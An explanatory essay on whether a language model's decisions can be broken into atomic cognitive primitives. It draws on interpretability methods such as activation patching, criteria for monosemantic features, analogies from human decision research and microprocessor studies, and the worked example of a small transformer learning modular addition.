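# Can an AI system's decisions be broken into atomic cognitive primitives?

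## What the question asks, and what a neural network is made of

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece. It learned to do this from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. People increasingly give these programs problems that require a decision. A textbook example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city on a list once, given the distances between them. *AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2025) studied how several language models handle this problem. Its example prompt has six cities, numbered 0 to 5, and lists the distances between all fifteen pairs, including 37 between City 0 and City 5, 44 between City 0 and City 1, and 26 between City 4 and City 5.

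Suppose a model answers 0–5–4–1–3–2–0, with a total of 195. It could have found this route by starting at City 0, always going to the nearest unvisited city, and then returning home. It could also have listed all 60 possible round trips, added up each one and kept the shortest, which with these distances is the same route. The answer therefore fits two procedures with quite different parts. The basic step of the first is finding the nearest unvisited city, while the second produces a new route, then adds and compares. These may also be the wrong parts. The network has to look up distances in the prompt somehow, and one could treat that lookup, or the arithmetic underneath it, as the basic operation.

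The general question is whether the processing behind decisions like this one divides into a limited set of units that recur across decisions. A *decision* here is the output a system selects for a given input, whether a single word or the answer at the end of long reasoning. A *decomposition* is a list of parts and a rule for how they combine to produce the behaviour. A *primitive* is a part that the decomposition uses to build larger operations and does not itself break down further. It is *atomic* if it does not divide into smaller parts of the same kind at a stated level of detail, called the grain. *Adaptive Composable Cognitive Core Unit (ACCCU)*, a 2025 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum for a modular AI system, raises "atomic cognitive primitives" as an open question. The proposal is presented as a conceptual vision, with no claim that it is feasible.

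The question may be whether an outside analyst can break down the system's decisions, or whether the system can break down its own decisions and report the parts, as in the forum proposal. These readings need different evidence. An analyst who suspects that a part matters can remove it and watch the output. The system's report is more output from the same network, so an analyst still has to check it against what the network did. The outside analyst's version therefore comes first, and models' accounts of themselves matter mainly once there is an analysis to compare them with.

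### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), processes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A one-word answer may need only one pass. The responses that Lippl and colleagues analysed were typically 500 to 6,000 tokens long, and each token required its own pass.

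A neural network involves two kinds of numbers. *Parameters*, or weights, stay the same for every input once training ends. *Activations* are the intermediate results that the network computes for one particular input. Any information that City 5 is the nearest is in the activations, while the ability to find the nearest city is in the parameters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the parameters as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output.

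For each token, the transformer keeps a running total called the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's own vector, and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only route by which layers exchange information. The paper also points out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to treat the stream's individual coordinates as its parts.

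*Attention heads* move information from one token's position to another's. When a model is about to write the distance between Cities 4 and 5, a head could copy the number 26 from earlier in the prompt. Phi-4, one of the models in the route study, has 40 layers with 40 heads in each. Elhage and colleagues show that a head can be separated mathematically into two operations. One set of weights determines which earlier tokens to draw on, and another determines what to copy from them. Anyone who proposes the head as an atom therefore has to specify whether they mean the whole head or each of these operations.

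*MLP blocks* (for "multilayer perceptron") work on each token's vector separately and consist of *neurons*. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already added their results outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, so we should not expect each dimension to carry a single distinct piece of information.

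The parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program repeatedly compares the network's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The random starting values, and usually the order of the training examples, depend on a number called the *seed*. Training the same way with a different seed produces a network with different parameters that performs about as well. A part that appears under only one seed may therefore be an accident of that training run rather than something the task requires.

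### Features and circuits

Engineers build networks from heads and neurons, but a trained network may do its work in different parts, usually called features and circuits. Those names go back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image recognition that reported on thousands of hours spent studying single neurons, with most examples from a network called InceptionV1. The essay made three claims, all labelled speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second is that features connected by weights form circuits. The third is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which proved badly wrong, and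 they conceded that they had only anecdotal evidence for their own third claim.

Their car detector, for example, is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds when features from earlier layers indicate wheels at the bottom of a patch of the image and windows at the top. Both the parts and the rule for combining them can be read off the weights. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs, and has no neuron for cars alone. Olah and colleagues called this spreading *superposition*. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. Language models also have neurons that respond to unrelated things. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one in its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If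 a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that an analyst would want to consider separately.

So researchers began to look for features in directions rather than neurons. They now mostly find these directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The word "feature" has also come to be used more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses: a single neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry, and a node in a circuit. These uses share the idea of a property of the input that the network represents, usually modelled as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour.

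### Removing a part, and swapping it

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to show that a component is responsible, using the example of the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome".

A blunt way to test a component is *ablation*, which replaces its activations with zeros, or with their average over many texts, to see whether the network becomes less likely to answer "Rome". But activations carry many things at once: that the sentence is in English, that it states a location, that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component that handles any of these may spoil the answer. Zeros may also lie outside the range of values that occur in ordinary use. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, flags this problem for zero ablation in particular. The damage could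 then come from the unusual value and reveal little about what the component normally does.

*Activation patching* is more selective and uses a second sentence that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in". The analyst runs the model on both sentences and stores the activations, then reruns the Louvre sentence with one component's activation replaced by its value from the Colosseum run. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Pairing the Colosseum sentence with an Italian version of it would instead identify components that carry information about the language.

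The size of the effect is the fraction of the behaviour that the patch restores. Suppose "Rome" outscores "Paris" by 4 in the Colosseum run, trails by 4 in the Louvre run, and leads by 2 after the patch. The patch has moved the gap by 6 out of a possible 8, restoring 75 per cent of the behaviour. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, calculates this fraction as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where "clean" is the run with the behaviour and "corrupted" is the run without it.

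One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted Louvre run into the clean Colosseum run. This tests whether a component is *necessary* to keep the behaviour, whereas patching from clean to corrupted tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two together and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted input consists of random words. Patching the corrupted output of either the head or the neuron into the clean run removes "Prize". In the other direction, patching the head's clean output into the corrupted run does not restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's clean output restores it by itself, because that output already includes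 the head's contribution. An analyst who looked only for components that restore the answer would therefore find the neuron and miss the head.

Some networks contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails, so an important component can look less important than it is. A successful patching experiment also doesn't show that every component in a circuit is necessary. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines circuits as minimal subgraphs, but Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically test only whether the components they found are sufficient, and don't claim to have found the smallest set. This is a considerable problem for anyone who hopes to find atomic primitives this way.

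### Three places to look

Primitives might be features, the things a network represents. In the route problem, one feature might represent "City 3 is already on the route" and another "this number is a distance". Primitives might also be operations that the weights compute, such as fetching the number belonging to a given pair of cities. These could be described as circuits or as *parameter components*, which are vectors that add up to the network's weights, each meant to capture one mechanism. Or primitives might be steps of reasoning. Lippl and colleagues define an algorithmic primitive as "a minimal computational operation observed in a reasoning process", such as retrieving the nearest neighbour, and look for such primitives both in the text that a model writes and in its activations.

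These are three different objects, not one object at three levels of detail, so success with one does not necessarily carry over to the others.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that feature analysis describes activations in isolation, and that circuits are needed to explain how components interact. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates three easily confused questions: whether a network encodes some property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm leads from the input to the behaviour. For example, a network could encode the length of every road in a form that an analyst can read, but choose its route without using half of those lengths.

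A complete circuit for looking up distances would not reveal the model's reasoning either, because a model that always goes to the nearest city and a model that compares all 60 trips both need to look up distances.

The written steps do not reveal the circuits. In the route study, the model totals a trip in two formats. In one, it writes the distance before the pair of cities, as in "44 (0 to 1)", so it must work out which pair comes next before it can retrieve the distance. In the other, it writes the pair first, as in "0→5 = 37", and then only has to retrieve the distance. Lippl and colleagues found a cluster of activations that occurs with the first format but not the second, even though a reader would see both as the same step of adding up the distances. A model also does not write down every step. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers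 "Austin" after an internal "Texas" step, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) were able to observe and manipulate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Whether something is atomic also depends on the level of description. "Go to the nearest unvisited city" may be one step in a written solution, but at the level of the weights it requires retrieving several distances, comparing them and excluding the cities already visited. Lippl and colleagues accept that some of their primitives may break down into smaller ones. This isn't a contradiction as long as everyone states which level they mean.

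The evidence is also uneven. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest results for narrow behaviours, such as repeating a pattern seen earlier in the text, or picking "Mary" to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". It reports a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and explaining reasoning or planning in the largest current systems. Some recent work does examine one decision at several levels together. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) combines representations, circuits and features to study the decision whether to call an external tool.

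## What separates a meaningful decomposition from a trivial one

In one sense, every decision an AI system makes already breaks down into atomic parts. The system runs on digital hardware, and any digital computation can be built entirely from NAND gates, which take two bits and output 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. People who ask about cognitive primitives want a different kind of answer, but explaining what is wrong with this one takes some work.

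### The NAND argument

The argument's premise is that the hardware reaches a decision entirely through operations on bits. The hardware stores each parameter and activation as a fixed number of bits, and multiplying or adding two of these values turns some bits into other bits.

The next premise is that NAND gates can carry out any such operation. Sending the same bit to both inputs of a gate flips that bit. Three gates are enough to test whether a bit *a* is greater than a bit *b*. The first flips *b*, the second takes *a* and the flipped *b* as inputs, and the third flips the second gate's output. The final output is 1 only if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Comparing longer numbers takes more gates. Gates wired in a loop can store a bit, so NAND gates also provide memory.

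Some arrangement of NAND gates therefore computes exactly what a language model computes when it answers the route problem with 0–5–4–1–3–2–0. The gates are indivisible, at least as logic, because each is made of transistors, not smaller gates. They are also reusable and complete, since every step of every decision uses the same gate and the gates account for the whole computation.

But reducing the model to NAND gates doesn't explain why it chose that route. A program that always goes to the nearest city, one that compares all 60 round trips, and one that runs a payroll all reduce to the same kind of gate. Everything specific to the decision is in the wiring, and a complete wiring diagram is a much less readable copy of the program. An analyst could run the diagram and get the same route, but could also have got it from the model. The choice of NAND is also arbitrary, since NOR gates, which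 output 1 only if both inputs are 0, would work just as well.

The gate diagram contains the explanation, but finding it means grouping gates into adders, comparators and larger units. The explanation is then in terms of those units rather than individual gates.

The opposite extreme is to count the whole network as one part. This list is complete and as short as possible, but now everything specific to the decision is inside the part. A lookup table, with one part for every possible input, fails for a different reason. Suppose a system chooses among three flats, each with two ratings from 2 to 7. The table needs 6⁶, or 46,656, entries of the form "given these ratings, choose flat B", one for each possible set of ratings. Each entry is clear but applies to only one input, and the table is useless once a fourth flat is added.

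Before examining a digital system with a finite set of inputs, we already know that it has all of these decompositions. A meaningful decomposition must be one that could have turned out false. It should also break two systems that give the same answers by different procedures into different parts, or into the same parts in a recognisably different arrangement.

### Elementary steps in human choice

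Psychologists faced the same problem with people in the 1980s. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1986) observed in *Cognitive Effort and Decision Making Strategies* that researchers in other areas of cognitive psychology routinely divided strategies into a small set of shared components, but that hardly anyone had tested this for decisions. Bettman and his colleagues used *elementary information processes* as their components, an idea from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. These are small mental steps such as reading a value into short-term memory, comparing two values, adding them, or eliminating an option.

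Suppose someone rates three flats on rent and location, with a weight of 4 for rent and 3 for location. Flat A scores 6 for rent and 3 for location, B scores 5 and 6, and C scores 2 and 7. With *weighted adding*, the person multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. A gets 33 points, B gets 38 and C gets 29, so they choose B. Someone who judges only by the more important attribute, rent, chooses A, which has the highest rent score.

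Weighted adding takes 6 multiplications, 3 additions and 2 comparisons. Judging by rent alone takes 3 reads and 2 comparisons, provided the person already knows that rent matters more. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, use a stricter count, in which weighted adding also takes 12 reads because the person looks up the weights again for each flat. Judging by rent alone then takes 5 reads and 3 comparisons, because the person must also read and compare the two weights. The table shows these counts beside their time estimate for each operation. It is based on the assumption that someone judging by rent alone discards each losing flat as a separate step.

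| Operation | Estimated seconds | Weighted adding | Most important attribute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1.19 | 12 | 5 |
| Multiply | 2.23 | 6 | 0 |
| Add | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Compare | 0.09 | 2 | 3 |
| Eliminate | 1.80 | 0 | 2 |

These figures add up to about 30 seconds for weighted adding and about 10 seconds for the simpler rule. Participants averaged 35.0 and 17.0 seconds on problems of this size. The sums should be somewhat lower because they leave out any fixed time for starting a problem and clicking on the answer.

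Unlike the gates, the counts also come with an explanation of the choice. The person who took flat A never looked at location, so raising flat B's location score from 6 to 7 would not change their mind.

The times come from seven adults, who chose between job candidates on a computer. They learned six strategies and used each in a separate session, on 20 problems with two to six candidates and two to four attributes. The ratings were hidden in a grid, and a cell opened only when the participant moved the mouse to it. If someone went to a cell the strategy did not call for next, it stayed shut and the computer buzzed after two seconds. This let Bettman and colleagues work out how many operations each choice should have required. They dropped the 12.2 per cent of trials in which a participant chose wrongly or strayed too far from the prescribed order.

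They then checked how well the counts predicted the time each choice took. The number of reads alone explained 75 per cent of the variation. Counting all the operations, each with its own estimated duration, explained 84 per cent. So most of the predictive power came from how much information people looked at, and what they did with it added nine percentage points.

A further test matters more for the question of primitives. Bettman and colleagues let the duration of each operation vary between strategies, and this did not significantly improve the fit. An addition apparently takes about as long in one strategy as in another. If "adding" had been a loose label for several different mental activities, its duration should have varied with the strategy. Durations taken from earlier studies of other mental tasks also did well, explaining 81 per cent of the variation. Durations did differ between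 people, and allowing for this raised the share explained from 84 to 90 per cent.

The results for felt effort are weaker. Participants rated the difficulty and effort of each choice, and the weighted counts explained 59 per cent of the variation in these ratings. A model that used only the problem's size and the strategy's name explained 57 per cent, so the operations added very little. For response times, this simpler model explained 65 per cent of the variation, compared with 84 per cent for the weighted counts.

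The study also has problems that recur in work on neural networks. Strategies with many comparisons also had many eliminations. Bettman and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of problems and kept the one with the lowest correlations, but the correlation between these two counts was still 0.85. The regression may therefore have assigned some of the time spent comparing to eliminating, which could explain why its estimate was near zero for comparing and long for eliminating. The "read" operation includes moving the mouse, so its name is slightly misleading. Bettman and colleagues also accept that multiplication could break down further, and describe their choice of level as a theoretical judgment.

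A bigger limitation is that the participants were told which strategy to use. The study shows that a short list of operations accounts for the time known strategies take, but not that an observer could have discovered those strategies. In a final session, participants could use any strategy. The three slowest at arithmetic searched the grid less evenly, which fits with avoiding weighted adding, but seven participants are too few to establish this.

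### Where one part ends and another begins

Bettman and colleagues could list their parts in advance. Nobody has such a list for a trained network, so we need some reason to draw the boundaries in one place and not another. Herbert Simon suggested one in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak, though not negligible.

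His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between cubicles inside a room insulate badly. For two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, the entries below give the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference, in arbitrary units.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
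| A2 | 100 | – | 1 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | – | 100 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |

Say the two cubicles in room A start at 26 and 18 degrees, and the two in room B at 14 and 10. After a few hours, both cubicles in room A are close to 22 degrees and both in room B are close to 12. After some days, the whole building is close to 17. An analyst can therefore ignore room B when studying room A in the short run. In the long run, room B affects room A, but only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough.

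The same matrix shows why other groupings are worse. If an analyst grouped A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, both strong links would run between the parts. The analyst would have no useful average to take and could not study either part alone over any stretch of time. Near-decomposability, unlike reducibility to NAND gates, is therefore a property that a proposed set of parts can lack.

Decomposability comes in degrees, and the parts depend on how strong a link must be to count. In chemistry, a threshold just below the strength of a covalent bond, which joins atoms within a molecule, divides matter into molecules, while a threshold above that strength divides it into separate atoms. Both divisions are correct at their own level of detail.

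Nothing guarantees that a neural network is nearly decomposable. Only a tiny fraction of possible matrices are, although Simon thought that systems of this kind were common in nature. He also acknowledged that we might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without such a hierarchy. He had to loosen his definition to accommodate the economy, because consumption interacts strongly with most industries. A transformer presents a similar difficulty, because its shared residual stream permits strong interactions between distant layers. Researchers have to measure whether training produces weakly connected parts inside it.

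### The Donkey Kong transistor

Once the boundaries are sensible, an analyst still has to find out what each part does. The natural approach is to remove the part and see what stops working. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this and other methods from neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip that ran the Apple I and early video games, and treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours.

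"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports removing a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. A researcher who took this at face value could mistakenly conclude that a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong was specialized for that game.

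Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, and one game needs some circuits that another does not. The causal result is correct, since Donkey Kong doesn't start without that transistor. The mistake is naming the transistor after the game. Testing a fourth game that needed the same circuit would reveal this.

The correct description of the chip is a hierarchy in which transistors make up NAND gates, gates make up one-bit adders, and these make up an adder for whole bytes in the chip's arithmetic unit. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy. One analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. The simulation gave access to the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, so lack of data was not the obstacle. People who study neural networks have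 much the same access to every parameter and activation, and should not expect it to be enough.

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, which asks whether examining a processor is the best way to learn about the processes behind behaviour, concludes from the result that interventions on the chip could not explain how it worked. That may be too pessimistic for neural networks. The test recorded only whether a game started, and each game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording themselves suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Activation patching aims for a similarly narrow test by using closely matched inputs.

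### Criteria that come apart

Most researchers who look for basic units in language models want them to be *monosemantic*, meaning that each unit carries a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that this goal is underspecified. It finds five tests in current use:

- the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
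- its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language;
- it plays a single causal role in the model's computation;
- it cannot be split into smaller components.

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. According to the paper, some of the tests provide only inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, while others identify properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Only two conditions define monosemanticity: the unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

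*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) discusses a neuron that is active both when a text is about a lender and when it is about a riverside. The neuron may simply respond to the word "bank", which English uses for both, but standard measures treat it as combining two unrelated concepts. Someone sorting its inputs by meaning would find it incoherent, even though it could play one clear role in the computation. In that case, splitting it into a money part and a river part would make the explanation worse.

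*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders which reconstruct activations accurately from few features often fail to learn monosemantic features, those with a single meaning each. An analyst who picks the autoencoder with the best reconstruction may therefore end up with features that mix several meanings.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines basic units without reference to meaning, using two scores. *Fidelity* measures how accurately the units reconstruct the network's activations. *Stability* measures how distinguishable the units remain from one another, not whether retraining the network produces the same units. If each activation combines at most *K* units, and the largest overlap between any two units is below 1/(2*K* − 1), then no other combination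 of *K* or fewer units produces the same activation. This limit falls from 1/5 for three units to 1/99 for 50, so the units must overlap less when activations combine more of them.

Individual neurons score high on fidelity and low on stability. Their high fidelity is trivial because their values are the activations, so no information can be lost. Publicly available dictionaries of features are more stable but lose information. Hu and colleagues trained a new type of autoencoder that scored 97 out of 100 for fidelity and nearly 100 for stability on Wikipedia text in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A widely used type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, scored 89 for fidelity and 39 for stability. High fidelity and high stability are therefore compatible, but both scores describe activations and don't measure whether later layers use the units.

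Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start instead from what a person needs to explain a model's output. They want a one-to-one match between concepts and units, with no unused units and only a few active on any input. They count a unit as atomic if the explanation assigns responsibility to it directly and doesn't break it down further within the chosen framework. The person explaining therefore partly decides what is atomic. Their approach also presupposes a correct set of concepts to match, which nobody has for a language model.

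Zhang and Wang found that a few features account for a disproportionate share of the activity in a typical autoencoder. Out of thousands of features, the ten that fire most often contribute a median of 7.8 per cent of the activity on each input. The features that contribute most tend to duplicate one another and to be harder to interpret, so a dictionary can get a good average score even when these features are poor. Zhang and Wang also say that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal claims, which depend on how later layers use the features.

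### Seven demands on a decomposition

These cases suggest seven demands that a decomposition should meet before anyone calls its parts cognitive primitives.

| Demand | What it requires | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Non-trivial | Systems that reach the same answers by different procedures come apart differently. | Explaining every program with the same NAND gates, or with one part that contains everything |
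| Indivisible at a stated grain | Splitting a part further does not improve the explanation at the level of detail that the analyst has named. | Calling a part atomic because nobody has tried to split it |
| Causally faithful | The parts that the analyst lists for a decision suffice for the output, and removing any combination of the others leaves it unchanged. | Building an explanation on information that the network contains but does not use |
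| Identifiable | The evidence does not support a different list of parts equally well. | Crediting "eliminate" with time that may belong to "compare" |
| Reusable | A part does the same job in different decisions. | A lookup table with one entry per input |
| Combinable | A stated rule produces the output from the parts, including for new combinations of them. | An inventory of parts with no account of how they lead to a choice |
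| Correctly named | The description of a part predicts what it does on new inputs and tasks. | The Donkey Kong transistor |

These requirements have different origins. Non-triviality is a response to the NAND argument, and some methods pursue something like it by training for short descriptions. The requirements of a stated grain and a causal role follow the two defining conditions in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*. The stricter requirement about removing parts in any combination comes from researchers who decompose a network's parameters. Hu and colleagues give a precise version of identifiability for activations, but their condition only ensures that each activation has one description within a given dictionary, and a different dictionary might fit just as well.

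The demand for reuse has a theoretical basis in what Sharkey and colleagues describe as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning, that networks generalise because they share computation between cases. If so, a decomposition without shared parts would miss what makes a network work on new inputs. Bettman and colleagues tested reuse directly by comparing durations across strategies. Their method also depends on combination, since it builds every strategy from the same operations. The demand for correct names reflects the procedure that Sharkey and colleagues recommend, in which an analyst divides the network, describes the parts, and then tests the descriptions separately. None of these works sets out all seven demands, and the combined list is not an accepted standard in the field.

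A decomposition can meet most of the listed criteria and still be useless. NAND gates are indivisible as logic, reusable, combinable and correctly named, but they fail because they are trivial and because NOR gates would serve equally well. By contrast, the operations people use in choosing are informative and appear to recur across strategies, but the experiment did not test the effect of removing one, and the data could not fully separate comparing from eliminating.

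## A worked example: a small network that adds in modular arithmetic

Researchers have come closest to a full list of a network's parts in one that does modular addition. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour dial. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and its decision is which of those 113 numbers to give as the answer.

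There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but still failed on the others, much as a lookup table would. It answered the unseen sums correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*. The final network therefore had to contain some kind of procedure.

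### Adding with angles

The procedure turns each number into an angle. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.

Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, or 60 after a full turn, which is the position of 2. A network that has only the cosines and sines can get there with two trigonometric identities:

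cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 and 5, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the angle per step. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. Another identity rewrites the score as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*). Since cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are the same for every input, they can be part of the weights, and the last step is a weighted sum. For candidate 3, where *wc* is 90 degrees, the sum is 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87.

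That is too close to the right answer's score of 1. Placing the numbers on a second circle in a different order widens the gap. At frequency *k* = 5, each step covers 150 degrees instead of 30, so 1 and 3 are now almost opposite 2. The table shows the scores for 9 + 5 on each circle and their sum.

| Candidates | Steps from the right answer | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
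| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0, 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5, 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 10 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7, 9 | 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 1. With 113 numbers, wrong answers are harder to separate from the right one because the numbers are packed more tightly around the circle. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same error scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. An error of 16 scores 0.99 and 0.96 at these frequencies, so the network needs a third frequency to lower its total. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

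### Evidence for the account

A Fourier transform rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves. With 113 numbers there are 56 distinct frequencies, and a network that stored its numbers in a way unrelated to waves would probably show a mixture of most of them. Only six are notably strong in this network's input vectors, and the later parts use five of those. Nanda and colleagues then fitted the predicted formula, a weighted sum of five cosines, to all 1.4 million output scores (113 for each sum), and it explained 95 per cent of their variation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency.

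A pattern like this could exist without affecting the network's answers, so the ablations are more important evidence. Nanda and colleagues measured the *loss*, which is low when the network puts high probability on the right answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so whatever else the network had learned was making its predictions worse. They also tested the ten directions in the neurons' activations that correspond to the cosine and sine of each of the five frequencies. Keeping only these ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

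The researchers also used the frequencies to follow the network through training. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised its training sums without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training sums, so the parts were forming well before performance on unseen sums improved. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

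Four more networks, trained the same way from different seeds, used the same procedure but only three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. All five networks had the same kind of part, but the specific frequencies depended on the seed, and no two networks shared more than one. This is a fairly minor difference because 113 is prime, so every frequency covers all 113 positions in a different order.

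### The Clock and the Pizza

The identities require multiplication, since cos A cos B is a product. An attention head can multiply because it scales what it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on addition modulo 59 with its attention fixed so that every head gives the two numbers equal weight. This network cannot multiply in that way, but it still learned the task perfectly. They called the procedure that uses multiplication the *Clock* and the one this network learned the *Pizza*.

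The Pizza starts from the same circle but averages the two points. For 9 and 5 on the twelve-hour dial, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies inside the circle at 210 degrees. This angle is half of 270 + 150, so doubling it gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60, the position of 2. For 1 + 1, the average is at 30 degrees, which also doubles to 60. All pairs that add to 2 have their average on the line through the centre from 30 to 210 degrees. The network has to determine which line the average is on, or which pair of pizza slices it falls into.

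This goes wrong for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 10 and 4 is exactly at the centre, where all the lines meet. The formula for the scores shows the same weakness:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is 0.5 for 9 + 5, which halves every score, and 0 for 10 + 4, which makes every score 0. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network's input vectors, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4 per cent right and the Clock network got 100 per cent.

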